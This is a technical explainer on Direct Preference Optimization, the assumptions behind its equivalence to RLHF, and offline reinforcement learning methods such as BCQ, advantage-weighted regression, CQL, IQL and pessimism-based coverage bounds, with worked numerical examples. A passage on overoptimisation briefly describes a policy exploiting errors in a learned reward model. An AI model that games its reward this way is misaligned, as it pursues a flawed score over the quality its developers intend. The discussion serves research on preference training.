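# When DPO's assumptions fail: preference fine-tuning and offline reinforcement learning

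## What DPO optimises and what its derivation assumes

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons, each of which records a prompt, two responses to it, and which response a judge preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF fits a separate model that scores responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with a loss function that fits in a few lines of code.

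DPO spread quickly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists Zephyr-β (October 2023), Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant. The case for using DPO rests on a proof that, under certain conditions, it produces the same model as RLHF. The proof is short, and following it step by step is the easiest way to see what those conditions are.

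### Policies, comparisons and rewards

A language model writes its response $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation, and in the DPO literature the policy is the language model itself.

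A pretrained model only continues text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name and then continues with calendar trivia and stray web metadata. Before preference training, developers usually put the model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches it the question-and-answer format by training it to reproduce good example responses. A frozen copy of the SFT model then commonly serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the baseline for measuring every change in probability during preference training.

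The comparisons themselves are triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $y_w$ is the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. To learn from them, both RLHF and DPO usually suppose that a hidden score lies behind the judges' choices. This latent reward, $r^*(x,y)$, is a single number for each response to each prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

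$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward advantage of 1 raises the better response's chance to 73%, and an advantage of 2 raises it to 88%. DPO depends on the fact that only the difference in reward matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged.

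We also need a measure of how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the average of $\log\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$ over responses $y$ drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows when $\pi$ puts much of its probability on responses that are rare under the reference.

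### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF begins with a reward model $r_\phi$, often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Developers choose its parameters $\phi$ so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. With the reward model in hand, they train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

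The expectation is over prompts from the dataset and responses sampled from the policy. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. The larger it is, the less the policy moves. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

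Sampling text is not differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent does not apply directly to this objective. Developers have typically used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes limited updates.

The real target is the same objective with the true reward $r^*$ in place of the learned $r_\phi$. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO against this objective, so both methods are held to the same standard. Since $r^*$ is not observed, both can only approximate the target. RLHF does so through a fitted reward model, and DPO does so directly from the preference data, without fitting a separate reward model.

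### On-policy, off-policy and offline data

PPO and DPO differ most visibly in where their training responses come from. Data are on-policy if the current policy produced them and off-policy if a different policy did. PPO is on-policy because it generates responses, updates the model on them, then discards them and generates more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts generation at 60% of the compute for methods of this kind. It classes DPO as off-policy because DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, which becomes less representative of the policy's own responses as the policy changes.

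"Offline" is stricter than "off-policy": an off-policy method may still collect new data, whereas offline reinforcement learning uses only a fixed dataset. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, uses "offline" instead of the older term "batch" because "batch" can also cover methods that gather data in rounds. Offline reinforcement learning calls the policy that collected the data the behaviour policy. For language models, "sampling distribution" is a more natural name for the mixture of models and people that wrote the responses in the dataset, and its symbol is $\mu$. A central question in offline reinforcement learning is how well $\mu$ represents the responses of another policy, and the field has developed coverage coefficients to measure this.

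The preference-learning literature uses "online" and "offline" more loosely. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, finds no agreed definition of either term. Some researchers count even RLHF as offline when its reward model stays fixed, arguing that a frozen reward model cannot consistently represent the people whose preferences it imitates. The survey follows the common convention that RLHF is online and DPO is offline. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) describes a middle case it calls batched on-policy learning, in which developers repeatedly collect new responses and may mix in older data. DPO in its original form neither samples from the model during training nor collects new labels.

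### The optimum of the objective

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective and asks which policy maximises it. Take a single prompt and any reward function $r$. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x).$$

This multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and then divides by $Z(x)$, the normaliser, so that the results sum to one. With a little algebra the objective for that prompt becomes

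$$-\beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The second term does not depend on $\pi$, so the only way to raise the total is to shrink the KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues took this result from earlier work.

For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. Their reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$.

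| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log of optimal over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.279 | −0.768 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.379 | 0.232 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.343 | 1.232 |

The fourth column sums to $Z \approx 2.154$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the optimal probabilities. The optimum scores $\log Z \approx 0.768$ on the objective. Leaving the reference unchanged would score 0.5 (an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty). Putting all the probability on C would give a reward of 2 and a penalty of $\log 10 \approx 2.303$, for a total of about −0.303.

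The most probable response at the optimum is B, although C has the higher reward. C's starting probability is so much lower than B's that, at $\beta = 1$, raising it above B's would add more penalty than reward. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 changes the optimum to about (0.072, 0.268, 0.660), making C by far the most probable response.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

For a real language model nobody can use the formula for $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens alone. Rafailov and colleagues got round the problem by reading the formula backwards. Write $\ell^*(x,y)$ for the log of the ratio $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Taking logs and rearranging then gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

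$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \ell^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The intractable term is still there, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference it cancels:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta\,\big(\ell^*(x,y_1) - \ell^*(x,y_2)\big).$$

The last column of the table confirms this. The log ratio rises by 1 from A to B (−0.768 to 0.232) and by 1 again from B to C, matching the original reward differences. Each log ratio is lower than the corresponding reward by 0.768, which is $\log Z$, but this shift doesn't affect comparisons because it is the same for every response.

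Rafailov and colleagues prove that this change of variables does not limit which Bradley-Terry preferences can be modelled, provided that the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities under Bradley-Terry and the same optimal policy. Each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so fitting a policy is a way of fitting a reward.

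What remains is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$. Its implicit reward is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

and DPO chooses $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

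This is the loss from the reward-modelling stage of RLHF, with the implicit reward replacing $r_\phi$. The derivation uses the Bradley-Terry model only at this step. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that writing the reward as a log ratio requires no particular model of preference, so other models can replace Bradley-Terry in the likelihood. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for rankings of more than two responses.

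The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A descent step raises the winner's log probability and lowers the loser's. The factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1. When training starts from the reference policy, every implicit reward is zero, every pair has weight 0.5, and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. A pair's weight approaches 0 as the implicit reward ranks it correctly by a wider margin, and is near 1 if the ranking is badly wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found the weighting important. They tried a baseline that makes the same two changes to the log probabilities without the weight, and on summarisation prompts the resulting model repeated one word over and over.

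In the three-response example, C's reward is 1 higher than B's at the optimum, so judges who follow Bradley-Terry prefer C in 73.1% of comparisons and B in 26.9%. Each comparison that C won has weight $\sigma(-1) = 0.269$ in the gradient, and each that B won has weight $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. Frequency times weight is the same for both, so the gradient is zero. This requires B's wins to appear in the data in the right proportion. If the data contained only one comparison between B and C, and C won it, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened without limit.

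The loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so it can improve while the probability of the preferred response falls, as long as the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor.

### Where the assumptions enter

The RLHF objective already assumes that the whole response is a single action. The policy is given a prompt, picks $y$ from the set of all possible responses, and receives one reward. This setup is called a contextual bandit in reinforcement learning. It is natural for a short answer to a question, but less so when the model must act, read a result and act again, because part of the text then comes from the environment rather than the policy.

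DPO's objective defines both the penalty and the implicit reward relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so changing the reference changes the optimum that DPO approximates. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, developers also sample both responses in each pair from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ before collecting the labels. The derivation does not require this, because the identity between reward differences and log ratios holds for any two responses. However, the source of the responses determines which reward differences the training set contains information about, and this matters a good deal when the dataset is finite.

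The model that produced a public dataset is often unavailable. Rafailov and colleagues advise using the SFT model that generated the responses as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ wherever possible, and otherwise using a model fine-tuned by maximum likelihood on the preferred responses alone. They say only that this substitute helps to mitigate the distribution shift between the true source and the reference. Two of their three experiments needed some such compromise. The summarisation comparisons came from a different, though similarly trained, SFT model, and the dialogue responses came from an unknown large language model.

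Since then, training on responses from other models has become routine. According to Lambert, most popular DPO datasets now consist of outputs from various models, judged by a frontier model. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, the chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition on the reference. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the optimal policy gives the preferred response of every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This requires

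$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Responses B and C in the example violate the condition. With C as the preferred response, the left side is $\log(0.1/0.3) \approx -1.10$ and the right side is −1. Yet the DPO formula still gives the correct preference probability for that pair, because the log ratios differ by exactly 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is 73.1%. The optimal policy still fits the comparisons perfectly, so the "only if" looks too strong as a statement about the two methods' exact optima. The condition does identify when the shared optimum will favour the response that people favour. It will not do so if the reference favours the other response too strongly, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the same is true of RLHF's optimum. They also correctly observe that the DPO loss can fall during training while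 the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

The derivation defines $\pi^*$ as the maximiser over all probability distributions, but a real network can represent only some of them. Shi and colleagues call the requirement that the policy class contain the optimum realizability, and identify it as the key assumption behind DPO's design. They show that RLHF and DPO reach the same optimal value with unlimited data if the true reward $r^*$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*$ are both inside their model classes. If the reward model can represent $r^*$ but the policy class does not contain $\pi^*$, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and they construct a case where it does strictly better. RLHF can still optimise the policy under the correct reward, whereas DPO fits the policy's log ratios to the comparisons, and when a perfect fit is impossible, the best-fitting policy can differ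 from the best available one under that reward.

DPO's derivation relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption that a single reward function accounts for everyone's choices, and that the probability of one response being preferred to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that standard DPO treats annotators' preferences as uniform, which can tilt the model towards the majority's taste. RLHF usually makes the same assumption in its reward model, so a failure of the assumption is not by itself a reason to prefer either method.

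The last step of the proof assumes that the expected loss is minimised exactly and that the data contain enough comparisons on every response that matters. Under those conditions, the minimiser is $\pi^*$. Suppose that in the three-response example the dataset compares B with C any number of times but never includes A. The loss then fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of B and C, with C about 0.906 times as probable as B. Both $\pi^*$ and a policy that gives A a probability of 0.9, B about 0.052 and C about 0.048 have this ratio, so both attain the minimum loss. But the second policy puts most of its probability on A, the worst response, and scores about −0.09 on the RLHF objective, compared with 0.5 for the reference policy.

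Missing data can also affect RLHF, because the reward model can give the wrong score to a response absent from its training data. But RLHF's second stage samples from the policy, so a response that became common during training would at least receive a score and a KL penalty. DPO computes neither for responses outside its dataset.

### What Rafailov and colleagues claimed and left open

In their 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues claimed that DPO implicitly optimises the same objective as RLHF without a reinforcement learning loop, and that it is stable, takes little compute and works at least as well as existing methods. They tested this on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

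In the cleanest test, which was synthetic, GPT-2 large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and an existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The SFT model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier's scores determined the preferred one in each of the six possible pairs. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO with access to the true reward. Since that version had no errors from a learned reward, the gap must come from how well each algorithm optimised, and PPO is hard to tune. The set-up also suited DPO's assumptions, because the reference model had written all the responses and a single score decided every comparison. However, the higher-scoring response always won, whereas Bradley-Terry predicts that the lower-scoring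 one will sometimes win.

On summaries of Reddit posts, where the true reward is unknown, GPT-4 compared each method's output with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of head-to-head comparisons. In single-turn dialogue, the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat even Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model from which they had started DPO training. As a rough stand-in for PPO, they drew 128 responses from the fine-tuned model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO performed about as well as this baseline or better, with far less computation. These results support the claim that DPO was competitive with the RLHF of its day, but they do not establish that it is superior. Lambert interprets the later controlled comparisons as showing that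 DPO and its relatives performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning.

Rafailov and colleagues left open how a DPO policy generalises out of distribution, compared with a policy trained on an explicit reward. In their one experiment on this, they took the models trained on Reddit posts and had them summarise news articles. At the lowest sampling temperature, the setting with the least randomness, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. At a slightly higher temperature, the figures were 31% and 23%. They called this initial evidence and asked for a more comprehensive study. The experiment changes the prompts, so it has little bearing on what happens when the policy drifts towards responses that the comparisons never included, as in the example with response A. They also asked whether DPO could use unlabelled prompts, as PPO does, by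 labelling its own responses.

Their other open question was about overoptimisation, in which true quality declines while the learned reward keeps improving. In RLHF, the usual explanation is that the policy has found errors in the reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it was unclear what form the problem would take, if it arose at all. In the dialogue experiment, DPO's win rate fell slightly late in training, and the authors asked whether this was an instance of overoptimisation. New theory on the question was still appearing in February 2026, with *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026).

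## How offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed dataset

Several years before DPO appeared, researchers in offline reinforcement learning studied the problem of actions missing from the data, like response A in the last example. They worked mostly on simulated robots and games, where a policy makes many decisions in a row, so describing their methods requires some terms that are not needed for DPO, which involves a single prompt and response.

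### States, actions and the value of an action

In the standard set-up, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lay out as a tutorial, a policy observes a state $s$, picks an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$. The return is the sum of rewards over time, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies

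$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ would pick there. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average.

An offline dataset $\mathcal{D}$ consists of records $(s,a,r,s')$ that the behaviour policy $\mu$ collected. In DPO's contextual bandit, no state follows the response, so $Q$ equals the reward.

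Q-learning, a standard way of finding a good policy, adjusts $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ and then picks the action with the highest $Q$ in each state. The target doesn't depend on how the behaviour policy chose its actions, so in principle Q-learning can use data collected by any policy.

### Why maximising an estimate goes wrong

Suppose the dataset contains one action in a certain state many times, and the network correctly estimates its value as 0.5. Ten other actions never appear in that state. Each has a true value of 0, but the network's estimate for each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. These estimates are right on average, but the highest of them is 1 unless all ten are −1, which happens about once in a thousand times.

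The maximum therefore almost always falls on an action missing from the data. The policy gets 0 when it could have had 0.5, and Q-learning estimates the state's value as 1 instead of 0.5. The error then spreads to earlier actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an action that earns no reward itself but leads to this state gets a target of 0.9 instead of 0.45.

A policy that could act in the environment would try the overrated action, receive no reward and correct the estimate, but a policy learning from a fixed dataset can't do this. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They attribute it to actions missing from the data, too few samples of what happens after an action, and a training loss that gives most weight to actions common in the data, even when the learned policy prefers others.

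Their experiments used a simulated hopping robot and DDPG, an algorithm that trains a Q-function together with a policy to maximise it. In one test, two agents learned at the same time from the same stored experience, but only one collected it. The other did much worse in every trial. In another, an agent trained on a million transitions from an expert soon moved away from the expert's actions, and its value estimates diverged.

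More data of the same kind may not help. Levine and colleagues show that a similar algorithm's performance can rise and then fall sharply as training continues, even with larger datasets, so this is not ordinary overfitting. The problem also occurs with discrete actions. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), existing methods trained on Atari games did worse than the policy that had supplied the data. Still, plain Q-learning sometimes works offline. Levine and colleagues cite a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice improved it considerably.

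A one-step problem like DPO's has no later states, so errors cannot spread backwards. But maximising an estimated reward still favours responses whose scores are too high by chance.

### Staying near the behaviour policy

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed restricting the maximum to actions in the data. When every state and action can be listed, the target becomes

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a').$$

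In the numerical example, this leaves only the action worth 0.5, and the earlier action's target returns to 0.45. If the environment is deterministic and the data consist of complete trajectories, this rule provably finds the best policy that stays within the data. That policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy from any state in the dataset.

With continuous states and actions, exact repeats are too rare for such a rule to work. Their practical algorithm, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model to imitate the behaviour policy. BCQ draws $n$ candidate actions from this model, adjusts each by at most $\Phi$, and takes the one with the highest estimated $Q$. With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, BCQ only imitates the behaviour policy, and as both grow it approaches ordinary Q-learning. It matched or beat the behaviour policy in all of their tasks, including one where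 the demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. The 128-response baseline in Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue experiment has much the same structure, with a reward model in place of $Q$.

Another approach is to penalise distance from the behaviour policy. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, look for the policy with the largest expected advantage over $\mu$, subject to a limit on $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier $\beta$, which sets the price of moving away from $\mu$, gives

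$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(a \mid s)\, e^{A^\mu(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}.$$

To train a network towards this policy, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[e^{A^\mu(s,a)/\beta} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

This is imitation learning in which good actions count for more. At $\beta = 1$, an action with an advantage of 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight of an average action. Peng and colleagues cap the weights because a few can become very large.

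### DPO's optimum in earlier work

If $s$ is a prompt, $a$ a response and $\mu$ the reference policy, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the same policy as the optimum in DPO's derivation. The formula has an advantage where DPO has a reward, but the two differ only by $V(s)$, which depends only on the prompt and so does not change the optimum.

The three-response example confirms this. Its average reward under the reference policy is 0.5, so the advantages of A, B and C are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of its advantage gives 0.364, 0.495 and 0.448. Dividing by their sum gives 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343, the same probabilities as before.

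The formula also predates advantage-weighted regression. Peng and colleagues say their derivation is similar to the one Peters and colleagues used in 2010 for relative entropy policy search ("relative entropy" is another name for KL divergence). That method limits how far the new distribution over states and actions may move from the observed one, and its solution is also the observed distribution multiplied by an exponential factor. The objectives differ mainly in that relative entropy policy search maximises expected return, while Peng and colleagues maximise the improvement over $\mu$.

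DPO's contribution was to use the formula in reverse. Advantage-weighted regression uses known rewards to calculate how much to imitate each action, whereas DPO calculates the rewards from the policy.

The two losses also have different effects on responses missing from the data. Weighted regression raises the log probability of responses in the data, and because probabilities sum to one, this takes probability away from all other responses. If the data contained only B and C, the exact solution to weighted regression would give A a probability of zero, whereas the DPO loss would leave A's probability undetermined.

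Levine and colleagues doubt that a KL constraint is generally the best choice for offline learning. Suppose the behaviour policy picks uniformly among 100 actions. The data then cover every action, and even an unconstrained method may do well. But a policy that always chooses the best action has a KL divergence of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ from the behaviour policy, so a tight KL limit forces the learned policy to remain partly random. They argue that a better constraint would restrict the policy to actions that the behaviour policy takes reasonably often, and let it choose freely among them.

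### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the value estimates instead of constraining the policy. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, they minimise

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\big].$$

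The penalty pushes down the values of actions that $\pi$ favours and pushes up those common in the data. In a one-step problem with no sampling error, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(a) = r(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose two actions both have a reward of 1. The behaviour policy picks the first 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time, the policy under evaluation, $\pi$, picks them equally often, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The estimated value is about 1.05 for the common action, which is slightly too high, and −3.9 for the rare one. The average estimate under $\pi$ is about −1.43, well below the true value of 1.

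Kumar and colleagues prove that this average never exceeds the policy's true value if $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh sampling error, and that the required $\alpha$ shrinks with more data. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action has some probability in the data. One of their practical versions replaces the average under $\pi$ with $\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, a smooth version of the maximum, so that the penalty is largest for the actions with the highest current estimates.

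They report that CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods. But it can undervalue good actions that are rare in the dataset. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) proposes a variant whose targets use several steps of each trajectory. Kim and Oh claim that it reduces this excess pessimism and has guarantees that earlier conservative methods lacked, including performance no worse than the behaviour policy's.

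### Learning only from actions in the data

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating unseen actions altogether. Its value function is an expectile, a kind of average that weights errors above and below it differently. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, fit $V$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

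At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the ordinary mean. If two equally common actions are worth 0 and 1, then $V = \tau$, so $\tau = 0.9$ gives $V = 0.9$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best action in the data, without the algorithm evaluating any action outside the data.

*From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives 0.7 as the typical expectile. The resulting estimates are conservative compared with a maximum over all actions, including unseen ones. The paper describes them as more conservative than a simple average, which can't be right as worded, because an expectile above 0.5 is at least as high as the mean.

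Kostrikov and colleagues fit $Q$ separately, using an ordinary squared error with the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. If they took an upper expectile of these targets instead, an action that once led to a good state by luck would look good. The squared error averages over next states to remove this luck before the expectile picks out differences between actions. They then extract a policy with the weighted imitation loss of Peng and colleagues.

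The main lesson of IQL, according to the textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that offline learning can improve on the data without maximising over unsupported actions. Most of IQL's machinery serves to pass values back through many steps, which lets it combine good parts of different trajectories. In a one-step problem, $Q$ is the reward, $V$ is a baseline that cancels from the exact optimum, and IQL reduces to a form of advantage-weighted regression.

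### Coverage of one policy or of all policies

To say how much a dataset can teach about a given policy, we need a measure of how well the sampling distribution $\mu$ represents it. For prompts and responses, the coverage coefficient is

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The coefficient $C(\pi)$ has a minimum of 1, when $\pi = \mu$, and larger values mean worse coverage. If $\mu$ gives the three responses probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the optimal policy in the example has a coefficient of 1.78, and a policy that always gives response C has a coefficient of 10. If $\mu$ never produces response A, the coefficient is infinite for every policy that sometimes does. In a one-step problem without sampling error, CQL's estimate of a policy's value is the true value minus $\alpha(C(\pi) - 1)$, so CQL penalises poor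 coverage directly.

Older guarantees for offline methods typically require every candidate policy to have a bounded coverage coefficient, because the method might mistake any poorly covered policy for the best one. For language models, such a bound would be too large to be useful. There are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so at least one has a probability of $10^{-470}$ or less under $\mu$, and the policy that always gives that response has a coefficient of at least $10^{470}$. A more useful guarantee would require only that the data cover one good policy.

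Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show that choosing the action with the highest average reward can fail even when the dataset covers the best policy well. In their example, the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, and each of the others gives 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a dataset contains 990 records of the best action and one record of each of ten others. Coverage of the best policy is excellent, with a coefficient of about 1.01. But there is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten other records shows a reward of 1, and the action with the highest average is then one whose expected reward is only 0.25.

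Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain this by splitting the loss into three parts. Let $a^*$ be the best action, $\hat r$ the estimated reward, and $\hat a$ the action that maximises $\hat r$. For one step, their decomposition is

$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) = \underbrace{r(a^*) - \hat r(a^*)}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\hat r(a^*) - \hat r(\hat a)}_{\text{optimisation error}} + \underbrace{\hat r(\hat a) - r(\hat a)}_{\text{spurious correlation}}.$$

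The optimisation error cannot be positive, because $\hat a$ has the highest estimate. The spurious correlation is the problem, because choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to select one whose estimate is too high. Pessimism removes this problem by making each estimate a lower bound on the action's true value. The remaining loss then depends only on how well the data cover $a^*$.

Rashidinejad and colleagues obtain such a bound for rewards between 0 and 1 by subtracting a penalty from each action's average reward:

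$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}.$$

Here $N(a)$ is the number of times the action appears, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error. In the example, with $\delta = 0.001$, the penalty is about 0.07 for the best action and 2.24 for each of the others. The best action scores 0.43 and an action with one lucky record scores −1.24, so the rule selects the best action.

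With high probability, each true reward lies within $b(a)$ of the observed average. The penalised estimate of $a^*$ is then at most $2b(a^*)$ below the truth, and this also limits the total loss. Since $a^*$ appears about $N/C(\pi^*)$ times among $N$ records, where $\pi^*$ here is the policy that always picks $a^*$, the expected loss is at most of the order of $\sqrt{C(\pi^*)/N}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The same argument works with any other action in place of $a^*$, so the rule competes with every well-covered policy, whether or not the best one is among them. (Rashidinejad and colleagues define coverage by the largest probability ratio instead of the average, but for a policy that always picks the same action the two are equal.)

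Jin and colleagues extend the principle to problems with many steps. They also prove that no method can eliminate the intrinsic uncertainty, so a pessimistic method cannot find the best policy if the data contain almost no information about it.

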